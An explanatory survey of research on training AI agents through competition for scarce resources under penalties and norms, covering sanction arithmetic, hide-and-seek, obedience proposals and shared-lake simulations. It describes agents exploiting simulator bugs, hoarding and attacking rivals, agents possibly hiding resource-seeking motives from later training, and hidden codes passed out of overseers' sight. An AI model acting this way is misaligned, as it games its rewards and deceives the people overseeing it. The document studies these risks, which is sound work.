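# Training AI systems through competition for resources under social rules

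## What does it mean to train AI systems in competition under social rules?

Training AI systems in competition under social rules means having several systems compete for something scarce, such as food in a simulated world or an audience's votes, while penalties discourage certain ways of getting it. The systems learn from how much of it they get. Researchers who favour the approach hope it will produce capable systems that also cooperate and follow rules, while those who worry about it expect the systems to learn to hoard, collude and deceive. In the essay *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo describes a basic version in which researchers reward a group of agents for gathering virtual food, which makes them compete, and look for the general skills they learn in the process.

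An *agent* is an AI system that observes a situation, acts in it and receives the consequences. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. This rule is stored in the weights of a neural network, which are the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the weights so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Reward is a score that the designers attach to events. In *multi-agent training*, an agent's reward depends on what other agents do, and some or all of them are learning too. This is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the best action early in training may be a poor one later, after the rivals have changed.

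### The training loop

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a simulated world small enough to follow the process from start to finish. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, move around a grid for 1,000 steps and eat berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 berry colours is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the berry, and from then on each berry earns that agent 1 point instead of 4. The agents start with no information about which colour to avoid.

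The group has a rule against eating the poisonous colour, but agents can still eat it. An agent that does is marked by a change of colour that the others can see but it cannot. Every agent can also punish another by hitting it with a beam, which takes 20 points from the shooter. If the target is marked, it loses 35 points, the shooter receives 35 (a net gain of 15), and the mark disappears. If the target is unmarked, it still loses 35 points, but the shooter receives nothing.

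The learning algorithm then takes each agent's record of observations, actions and rewards, with sanctions already included in the rewards, and adjusts the weights to favour actions that brought in more reward. Training aims to increase the expected sum of future rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. With this value, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. The next episode starts with each agent's policy slightly changed, and the process repeats.

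Agents in this loop are never instructed to obey the taboo. A taboo berry earns an agent 4 points and a hit loses it 35, so even without the poison, eating the berry loses points on average once the chance of a hit passes about 11%. That chance depends on whether the other agents have learned to aim. As one would expect from this, Köster and colleagues found that agents first stopped shooting at unmarked neighbours, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only after that ate fewer taboo berries.

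Researchers in this area call the taboo a *norm*, a shared rule about acceptable conduct that others back with approval or punishment. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in much the same way, for patterns of group behaviour that rest on members' approval and disapproval of each other. The 35-point loss is a *sanction*, a penalty imposed for breaking a norm. The *enforcement mechanism* is the procedure that detects violations, weighs the evidence and imposes sanctions. An agent can always break a norm and take the sanction, whereas a wall physically stops it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the reward, which is the task reward minus λ times the sanction, where the sanction is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, so a violation reduces the reward by λ.

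Berries in Köster's world grow back quickly, so there is little competition for them. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made food easier to exhaust in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their apples regrow faster when more apples hang nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends.

### What the designer has to choose

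Almost anything countable can serve as the scarce resource that AI systems compete for. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated marketing agents competing for votes, chatbot services for market share, and fisheries for fish. The resource could also be computing power, money, training data or tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes).

Whether the total is fixed matters more. In a *zero-sum* game, every gain is someone else's equal loss, so two players have no reason to cooperate. A contest for a limited number of votes comes close to this. In a shared lake, however, the way agents fish changes how many fish there will be. Economists and computer scientists call such a lake a *common-pool resource*, a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse can destroy. It typically creates a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by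 acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The two cases also differ in whom the rules protect. A catch limit protects the fishers from one another, and all of them can benefit. A ban on deceptive advertising mainly protects the audience, which isn't competing, so the competitors as a group have less to gain from obeying it.

Studies also differ in where the rules come from. Köster and colleagues coded the taboo into the simulated world. Ye and Steinhardt gave their agents written norms adapted from real documents, including Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn from a public record of who punished whom, rather than from a written list of offences. Each agent learns to predict which conduct the group disapproves of and has a built-in motive to punish accordingly. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective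 Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents that share a depletable stock propose rules and vote on them.

Enforcement can be automatic, as in *NormGym*, which sanctions every violation immediately. Other agents can also enforce the rules, by firing a beam at the violator or filing a report. Peer enforcement takes few extra resources because the agents are already present, but they are also competitors and can file false reports against their rivals.

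Penalties range from a loss of points to expulsion. Agents in Perolat's orchard can use a beam to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps; the target loses the apples it would have picked, and the shooter loses the time it spent aiming. No rule specifies who should be hit, so agents can use the beam to attack rivals as well as to punish offenders. Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms remove offenders permanently, with zero reward from then on. Designers must also decide what happens to agents that broke no rule but earned little. These agents can stay in the game with their low scores or be replaced by imitations of the winners, roughly as in the voting experiment, where agents adopt the strategies of peers with higher payoffs. Imitation speeds up learning, but it copies any behavior that earned high rewards, including undetected violations.

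### From scratch, fine-tuned or only prompted

Experiments with very different kinds of agent go by similar names, and they support different conclusions.

Some agents, including Köster's and Perolat's, start from scratch, with random weights and no knowledge of food, rules or each other. If they end up hoarding or sharing, the causes must lie in the rewards, the rules, the other learners and the learning algorithm. This makes them good evidence about how incentives shape learning, but weak evidence about a system already trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness, promises and theft.

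A second kind of experiment takes a finished language model and *fine-tunes* it in the competition, changing its weights through further training on the competition's rewards. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did this with models from several families, using *self-play*, in which a model trains against copies of itself. One of their games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does, but both do worse if both defect. The researchers relabelled the choices A and B so that the models could not simply repeat what they had learned about the game from text. All the models began with average rewards above the level of purely greedy play, and ordinary reinforcement learning reduced them to that level. Because the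 same model is measured before and after, one can attribute the change to the training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also fine-tuned language models, optimising them for sales, votes and engagement with simulated audiences. Fine-tuning experiments can't easily show how much of the outcome depends on the model's earlier training. Piche's games were also limited to two players.

*Prompted agents* are already trained language models that are instructed to compete, with no change to their weights. Ye and Steinhardt's agents received their results and an instruction to improve after each round, and they kept the last five rounds in context, so their behavior could change during a run. Those changes depended on the text in context and did not alter the underlying model. Such experiments show how existing models behave in a competition and let researchers test enforcement mechanisms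 without training anything, but they can't show how training in the competition would have changed the models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that the results are hard to interpret. A model told that it is "participating in a public goods game" has probably encountered such games in its training data, and its instructions and training determine what it treats as being at stake. An observer therefore can't infer the group's norms from its payoffs, as one might if the agents knew only the payoffs.

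An agent described as "fine-tuned" may not have been trained by the competition it enters. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of their badly behaved agents by fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, then put them into a competition that did not change their weights. *NormGym* includes all three kinds of agent in one test: networks trained from scratch on each norm, seven prompted language models, and a small model fine-tuned on snapshots of recorded interactions. But the other inhabitants of its world follow fixed scripts, so none of the three faces a rival that learns. For any result in this field, it is useful to find out which rewards, if any, changed the agent's weights.

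### Four agents and a lake

A small example shows what sanctions have to achieve. Four agents fish a lake. An agent that overfishes gains 10 now, but fewer fish hatch and the group loses 16 later. The four share that loss equally, at 4 each. The overfisher therefore gains 10 − 4 = 6 overall, the other three lose 4 each, and the group loses 6.

| Other agents that overfish | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from overfishing |
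|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +6 |
| 1 | −4 | +2 |
| 2 | −8 | −2 |
| 3 | −12 | −6 |

In every row, an agent does better by 6 if it overfishes. All four therefore overfish and end at −6 each, although each could have had 0 if all had held back. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Agents keep taking as long as their gain exceeds their own share of the loss, a general condition that Perolat and colleagues draw from economics. The incentive to overfish is stronger in larger groups. With eight agents, each one's share of the 16 drops to 2, so overfishing nets +8.

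Now add a fine F that hits an overfisher with probability p. Overfishing costs pF on average, so restraint pays when

pF > 6.

If enforcement catches three overfishers in ten (p = 0.3), the fine must exceed 20 to make restraint the better choice in every row of the table. Above that level, the equilibrium moves from four overfishers to none. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar shift in learning agents, with a boycott instead of a fine. A detector identifies the rule-breakers, the compliant agents boycott them, and the equilibrium changes from general defection to general compliance.

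Real enforcement also makes mistakes. Suppose it fines a restrained agent with probability q. Restraint now costs qF on average, and the only thing that deters is the difference between the two expected fines:

(p − q)F > 6.

With q = 0.1, the fine has to exceed 30 instead of 20. A wrongful fine weakens deterrence as much as a missed offender does. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence Theory and Experimental Evidence* traces this result in the economics of crime to a 1986 model by Png.

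| Overfishers fined (p) | Restrained agents fined (q) | Fine must exceed | Average wrongful fine per restrained agent at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | no fine is enough | – |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |

A bigger fine can make up for poor accuracy, but only up to a point. In the third row, the threat of a fine above 60 keeps everyone from overfishing, but the restrained agents then lose 12 each to wrongful fines, twice what they would have lost on a lake with no rules. If nobody receives the fines, enforcement leaves the group better off only when q is less than half of p. Paying the fines out to someone reduces that loss, but if the money goes to the accuser, as in Köster's world, agents can make money by accusing others.

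Designers can also choose between catching more offenders and punishing them harder. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyzes this choice for applicants who game a screening test, assuming that closer auditing also flags proportionally more honest people. In the lake example, a fine of 30 with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 deters exactly as well as a fine of 10 with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and honest agents lose 3 on average in both cases. But an agent who is wrongly fined loses 30 at once in the first case. If harm grows faster than the size of the penalty, as it plausibly does when the penalty is removal, then relying on harsher penalties saves money on detection but does more harm to honest agents.

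Learning gives a further reason to prefer detection, because the inequality deals in averages and a learner only gets samples. A fine of more than 600 imposed one time in a hundred satisfies pF > 6, but an agent that overfishes every season in training will wait a hundred seasons on average for its first fine. Until then, overfishing will look like the better policy. Discounting also makes overfishing more attractive. If the damage to the lake arrives 100 steps later and γ is 0.99, the overfisher's share of the damage counts for only about 1.5 instead of 4, and pF has to exceed roughly 8.5.

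All of this describes agents whose conduct depends on what they have earned, which may not be true of prompted language models. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so breaking the rule was profitable when no penalty was mentioned, yet ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit should have made violation slightly less attractive, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% in Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that a stated fine can turn a prohibition into a price, an effect also seen in people. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026)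 found that sanctions did not change offenders' later conduct in a simulated town of prompted agents. However, they had designed the protocol they were testing, and a prompt had instigated the main offender.

Neither experiment changed any weights, so neither shows how such models would end up behaving if the fines and savings were used in their training. Piche's models are better evidence of that. They started out more cooperative than the payoffs of their games would predict, and reinforcement learning moved them to the greedy outcome.

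## Who has proposed this kind of training, and what was it meant to achieve?

People have proposed training AI systems in competing groups with two aims. The first is to make the systems more capable. Rivals set each other harder and harder problems, so researchers don't have to invent the problems themselves. The second is to make the systems safe. Some writers expected developers to use competition to increase capability, and looked for ways to keep the resulting agents obedient. Others thought that living in a society might itself teach AI systems to treat people well.

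### Competition as a supply of harder problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) started from a shortage of challenging training environments. An agent learns only as much as its environment requires, and researchers were building environments by hand, much as studios build video games. The paper illustrates the problem with a one-player version of the board game Go, in which the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The player soon finds that a line of stones along the edge is enough, and then has nothing left to learn. The two-player game has kept people busy for millennia because an opponent's stones get in the way.

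An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of ever harder tasks that arises because the other agents keep improving. Suppose one agent finds a good reply to its rival's strategy. That strategy now earns less reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the rival towards a new one, which makes the first agent's reply less effective. Neither agent needs built-in curiosity to keep learning.

The sequence of strategies can also repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, once a population has moved from rock to paper to scissors, rock wins again, and agents that have forgotten an old counter-strategy must relearn it. Designers of self-play systems therefore usually make agents play against a variety of earlier versions as well as the latest one. Scarcity adds another kind of pressure. In Malthusian reinforcement learning, the number of agents in a subpopulation grows with its success while the resource stays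 limited, so a successful policy leads to crowding until the policy is no longer good enough.

Social rules address problems within a group. A group that overuses a shared stock can punish the overusers, as in the fishing example. But punishing leaves the punisher worse off, and everyone would rather leave it to someone else, so the group needs another arrangement to make its members punish, and then someone to oversee that arrangement. Leibo and colleagues see this regress as useful because each solution gives the agents a new problem to learn from.

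They also describe a hypothesis about human evolution called *self-domestication*, in which small societies executed their most aggressive members and people slowly became more tolerant of strangers. They list how to reproduce this in software as an open question. It would work by selection, as when a designer replaces expelled agents with copies of the survivors, so the expelled agents would learn nothing from the penalty.

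### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on a game of hide-and-seek. They trained agents from scratch by self-play in a simulated physical world with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The teams competed over visibility. Hiders gained a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one while a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Any agent could grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only its own team could unlock it. Agents received no reward for touching the objects.

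The agents nevertheless worked through six strategies, each one an answer to the strategy before it.

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers bring ramps to the shelter and climb over the wall |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
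| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. Riding a box, which they call box surfing, depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, so a seeker that stands on a box and grips it takes the box with it. Two of the six stages therefore exist only because the simulated physics was wrong. Competition makes agents search hard for any advantage, whether it comes from a clever use of a ramp or a programming oversight.

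Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists further exploits from the same project. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When agents weren't penalised for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases picked up a box and kept running. In the main experiment, agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. This penalty is the closest thing in the game to a social rule, though the other players had no part in enforcing it.

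To test how much general ability the agents had gained from hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared them with untrained networks and with agents trained only to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, two involving memory and navigation and one that required placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at tracking hidden boxes. They also learned to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder a little more slowly than the untrained networks, even though they had often built shelters in hide-and-seek. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's own account, attributes this to skills so entangled with the original game that further training could not easily reuse them.

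Hide-and-seek is good evidence that competition can produce a long run of new strategies from a very simple reward, but it provides little evidence that the resulting skills are general. However, the standard network had only 1.6 million weights and the world contained little besides boxes and ramps, so the weak transfer may be due more to the experiment's small scale than to competition.

### Interaction as a source of data

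In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) restated the case in light of language models. These models learn from a fixed stock of data, and the researchers argue that progress will increasingly depend on finding new data. A model trained naively on its own output gradually loses the rare cases. A reinforcement learning agent produces new data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it settles into a routine and sees nothing new. Other agents keep disrupting that routine. In this proposal, agents compete for whatever the environment makes scarce, and their competition produces the data.

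The researchers take three social arrangements from biology. In the first, crowding and arms races push strangers to find resources that others have overlooked. In the second, lasting relationships let individuals cooperate selectively and copy one another. In the third, groups become so integrated that they act as a unit, as cells do in a body. Human societies are less integrated than that, but they use reputation, punishment and payment to direct self-interested people into specialised work. This is where norms enter the proposal. The researchers suggest combining all three arrangements, letting some parts emerge and building others in by hand.

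They propose this as a research direction, and wrote in 2024 that existing multi-agent algorithms did not yet achieve it. Learning in those systems typically settled into a fixed or repeating pattern. In two-player zero-sum games, the range of useful strategies narrows as the players get better. Hide-and-seek seems to fit this description, since Baker's team thought their game was unlikely to go beyond its six stages.

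Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that when individuals deal with each other repeatedly, they can benefit from returning favours and from cheating selectively. Others then benefit from detecting cheats, which gives cheats a reason to evade detection. The researchers suggest that this escalation might drive runaway growth in social intelligence. This matters for safety because, if they are right, deceit helps make the agents clever, and a designer who suppressed it completely would also remove some of the pressure on them to improve.

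### Obedience as part of the competition

Richard Ngo's series of posts *Shaping safer goals*, begun in 2020, considers what motives such competition might give AI systems. The first post, *Multi-agent safety*, compares this kind of training to human evolution. Our ancestors were never selected for modern jobs, yet people can learn them in a few years because humans had already evolved memory, abstraction and an understanding of other minds. Ngo imagines agents that compete to gather food, which might likewise invent new ways to communicate or form coalitions, and later need little extra training for real work. But gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any competition, so the agents could come to want these things for their own sake, and brief later training might only teach them to hide it.

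Ngo's remedy is to put instructions from humans into the simulated world during the long competitive phase, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often go against what the agents already want. A hungry agent that gathers food when told to may be acting only on hunger, but one that leaves food alone when told to is more likely being obedient, so the reward strengthens obedience. Ngo adds that some instructions could even be ones that people would object to in the real world, so that agents learn to put instructions above every other motive.

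One commenter on this proposal predicted that if an automatic score measured obedience to the order "jump" by time spent off the ground, agents would learn to jump off cliffs. The same commenter noticed a problem that arises only with several agents. If they all obey a voice from the sky, one of them can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction not in exactly the usual format, which is undesirable in a system that people will instruct in everyday language. Another commenter thought agents might obey only as a means to survive and gather resources. Ngo accepted this concern but hoped it would matter less if the instructions began early in training, before other motives were established.

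A later post in the series drops the direct commands and instead changes the environment to reward obedience. Ngo describes a planner that receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone, and a worker that shares the planner's reward but cannot see the instructions. The worker gets only short commands and feedback. The planner's goal changes even within an episode, so a worker that stops listening and keeps pursuing the previous goal loses reward. Each worker also trains with many planners so that it doesn't learn the habits of just one. Here the two agents have the same interests, and Ngo hopes the worker never develops goals of its own. A commenter pointed out that the setup doesn't require the pair to communicate in ordinary language, since a planner could hide a private code in sensible-looking sentences.

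In another post, Ngo ranks four kinds of training from safest to most dangerous: answering questions, performing limited tasks, performing general tasks in large simulations, and competing against other agents. Ngo also expects the dangerous kinds to be the easiest way to reach general intelligence, and therefore proposes starting with competition and moving the agent step by step towards question-answering as it becomes more capable. This plan depends on the guesses that safe training is hard mainly at the beginning and that the agent loses its competitive motives along the way. To help it lose them, Ngo suggests finding and removing, before each step, the parts of the network most responsible for pursuing goals.

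Developers of language models have mostly used the opposite order, training on text first and on tasks afterwards, as Ngo noted at the time. The fine-tuning experiments of Piche and of El and Zou also put competition last, so they provide little evidence about whether competitive motives would fade under later, safer training. Ngo's posts describe designs but report no experiments, and Ngo introduced the series as "speculative brainstorming".

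### Simulated worlds as a test of altruism

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposes using competition mainly to find out what agents are like. Agents would grow up in sealed simulated worlds, learn skills, and cooperate and compete to survive in harsh conditions. The winner would eventually gain magical powers and have to choose between giving up its own life to revive and permanently empower all the other agents, and keeping permanent power over the world at their expense. Cannell sees this as a rehearsal for the moment when a real AI system could either help people or displace them.

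Human judges with access to the agents' thoughts would score how they treated each other throughout. The agents would never see the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. Researchers would use the scores to compare designs for an agent's mind and develop those that produced altruistic agents. Cannell expects a well-designed agent to start by seeking power and skill for itself, as a child does, and gradually to replace that motive with concern for what others want. The agents in the simulation could also judge the winners by choosing whose world they would rather come back to life in.

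Cannell takes almost the opposite view of sanctions from Ngo, who attaches penalties to disobedience to create a motive. Cannell wants to remove every reason to behave well except the motive being tested, and even advises against worlds whose inhabitants believe in an afterlife with moral judgement, because fear of judgement would make selfish agents look good.

The approach requires agents that don't know what a simulation is. Cannell would therefore raise them in low-technology worlds, with magic in place of technology, and warns against placing an advanced system trained on much of the internet in one. That rules out capable versions of the language models used in most recent experiments in this field. Cannell described these worlds as still to be built, and suggested a text adventure run by a language model as the simplest useful version.

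### Morality as something agents negotiate

Other writers hoped that self-interest could lead AI systems to behave well. Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, draws on a theory that human moral rules survived because they helped groups cooperate. Hutchins imagines selfish agents with different goals that can trade with or steal from each other to get things useful for almost any goal, such as money, power, status or computing power.

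The rules in this proposal form a *moral code*, a list of actions that agents must or must not take. The code doesn't set their goals. To develop it, agents would judge whether particular actions are good or bad for themselves, turn those judgements into simple general rules, and ask what would happen if everyone followed them. They would then negotiate the details they still disagree about. Researchers could also score a code by how well the agents that adopt it do on average, and improve it with the optimisation methods used to train neural networks. A stable code has to include a duty to detect and punish violations, since otherwise free riders would exploit everyone who complied.

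Hutchins gives a deliberately silly example with three agents. One wants to make paperclips and will kill to do it, one wants profit from voluntary trade, and one wants to preserve biodiversity without violence. The group forces the paperclip maker to give up killing. Hutchins suggests that the profit-seeker might then sell the paperclip maker steel while the conservationist looks on helplessly. The example shows a weakness in the group's code, which protects agents that can bargain or retaliate, because the wildlife can do neither. Such a code would keep people safe as long as AI systems gained from dealing with them or feared them. In *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, Hutchins grants that the theory fails if any of its premises fail, and cites the Second World War as a catastrophic failure of human morality.

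*Half-baked alignment idea*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to address this imbalance of power. It proposes raising agents among others of very different intelligence, so that nearly every agent can expect to meet one much smarter than itself. The environment would reward *tit-for-tat* (cooperating first, then treating others as they treated you) with a bias towards cooperation. Food would be plentiful, but agents would need each other's help to get it, and a group of weaker agents could defeat a stronger one. The hope was that agents would learn to respect less intelligent beings because they wanted the same from more intelligent ones.

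Critics in the discussion asked what would stop an agent from creating many simple, loyal agents to support it. They also expected an arms race in faking cooperation, much like the one that Duéñez-Guzmán's team regards as a source of intelligence. The author replied that altruism is hard to fake, and that agents would gain less by faking it if food were plentiful. Another reader thought agents of roughly equal power would be safer, since they could join forces against any one that misbehaved.

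The author later added a rule that every agent loses points whenever a "non-copyable" agent is harmed. These agents stand for humans, who can't be restored from a backup. The designer's rule protects the weak directly, so the argument no longer depends on agents discovering for themselves that respect is to their advantage. The author only sketched this idea in the discussion and didn't test it in an experiment.

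### A simulated society that researchers built

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, built a simulated society and trained a model on the interactions in it. Their agents commented on each other's answers but did not compete for scarce resources. Ye and Steinhardt's contests were closer to competition under social rules, but involved no training.

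The researchers placed 100 prompted agents on a ten-by-ten grid and ran three such societies, each with a different OpenAI language model. An agent drafted an answer to a sensitive question, such as how to steal from a cash register without being caught. Other agents rated the draft and explained their ratings, and the first agent then revised it. Separate observer agents scored the answer before and after revision for how engaging it was and how well it fitted social values. The society's rule was that agents should revise their answers to get better ratings, and the only penalty for a bad answer was criticism. Each agent remembered its past answers and tried to stay consistent with them.

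Liu's team turned the records into 169,000 training examples and used them to fine-tune a different, smaller model with 7 billion weights, which had never been part of the society. The model learned to imitate good answers, then to criticise answers, and then to produce a good answer after seeing a bad one. For the first and last of these stages, the training minimised

J = J_best + λ Σᵢ max{J_best − Jᵢ + (r_best − rᵢ)M, 0}.

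Here J_best measures how unlikely the best-rated answer to a question is under the model, Jᵢ does the same for a worse answer i, the r's are the ratings, and M is a constant. The first term makes the best answer more likely. The second adds a penalty unless each worse answer is less likely than the best one by a margin that grows with the gap in ratings. The weight λ was 0.2.

Human raters scored the resulting model 7.35 out of 10 on a standard set of questions about helpful and harmless behaviour, against 6.54 for the best of the other training methods. On a harder version, which added a harmful answer to the end of each question to mislead the model, it scored 8.23 against 6.24, close to ChatGPT's 8.43. Without the last training stage, it scored only 6.59 on the harder version. But the examples in that stage also included a bad answer in the question, so the model had been trained on questions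 very similar to the test. Results on topics the simulation did not cover are better evidence of general improvement, and they are mixed. Accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.53 on a test of telling truth from misinformation, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 on one about moral duties.

All the rival training methods had the same records to learn from. The comparison therefore supports Liu and colleagues' way of using the records, but it can't show that the society was needed to produce them. The society's agents ran on much larger models, some of which had already had alignment training. One of these models, criticising and revising its own answers, might have taught the small model just as well.

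## What do AI agents do with a shared resource that can run out?

AI agents often take too much of a shared resource when nothing restrains them. This is true of agents trained from scratch and of many prompted language models, although some recent models manage a plentiful resource well. Letting agents talk and vote on laws can help, but much less when there isn't enough for everyone.

A group may preserve a shared resource because its members have worked out that heavy use now leaves less for later, or because they are repeating a habit. A language model can pick up such a habit in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. The reason matters because a habit may fail when circumstances change.

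### Trained agents in an orchard

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes pairs of agents trained from scratch in a game called Gathering. An apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed time after an agent picks it. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

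The researchers varied how quickly apples came back and how long a hit player stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and counted how often the agents fired. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples came back faster than one agent could pick them, agents had nothing to gain from removing a rival and did not learn to attack.

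Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, because firing at a rival takes time now and brings rewards later. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by hunting together, larger networks made agents more cooperative, because cooperation was harder to learn in that game. In both games, larger networks helped agents learn the harder behavior, whether or not it was good for the group.

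Apples in Gathering always grow back, so the agents can fight over them but can't destroy the supply. Agents can destroy it in the orchard studied by Perolat and colleagues, because the chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
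| 1–2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3–4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Thinning a dense patch to one or two apples therefore slows regrowth tenfold.

One agent's score says little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced several group measures. *Efficiency* is the number of apples that the whole group collects per step. *Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect them. In an episode of 1,000 steps, steady picking gives a value of about 500, while a group that strips the orchard evenly over the first 200 steps scores about 100. *Equality* is

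E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is agent i's total and N is the number of agents. It is 1 when everyone collects the same amount. With twelve agents, it falls to 1/12 if one of them takes everything. A fourth measure, *peace*, is the average number of agents that are in play rather than knocked out by the beam.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents picked apples as they came across them and the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became so good at picking that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

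The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to knock each other out with a beam, not because they had learned restraint. At first they did this only when apples were very scarce, but later they also did it when apples were more plentiful. Some agents were always out of play, so fewer were picking apples and the orchard survived. Efficiency ended slightly above its starting level, while peace kept falling. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

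In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small area, drove the others out and harvested there without exhausting it. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining map, and each collected less than the agent that could fire. An agent alone on a map also learned to harvest sustainably, so the territory seems to have worked by giving one agent the full benefit of its own restraint.

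Territory also produced inequality. When all the agents could fire and walls divided the orchard into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Extra entrances or open ground removed this advantage.

Each of these agents had a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which learned which actions had led to reward in similar situations. None of the agents could reason about what would happen to the orchard. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". The agents had no pretraining, so they learned these habits entirely from the game.

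Later researchers kept the games and measures but changed the agents. Some altered the rewards to make cooperation last. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering, but language models write the agents' policies. Researchers made a larger change when they used language models as the agents sharing the resource, since these agents can read the regrowth rule, do the arithmetic and talk to each other.

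### A lake shared by language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents, all prompted copies of a language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. A run lasts twelve months.

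The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake forever, or 10 tons per agent. Taking slightly more each month is enough to ruin it. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After the second month's catch, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the group wants to take in the third month.

The researchers also wrote two versions with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. The prompts encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. Each model played each version five times. A run counted as *survival* if the resource lasted all twelve months.

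| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 1.0–1.8 |

Several of the models in the last row emptied the resource in the first month of every run. Their agents got 20 tons each, but would have gotten 120 tons each over the year if they had taken less at first.

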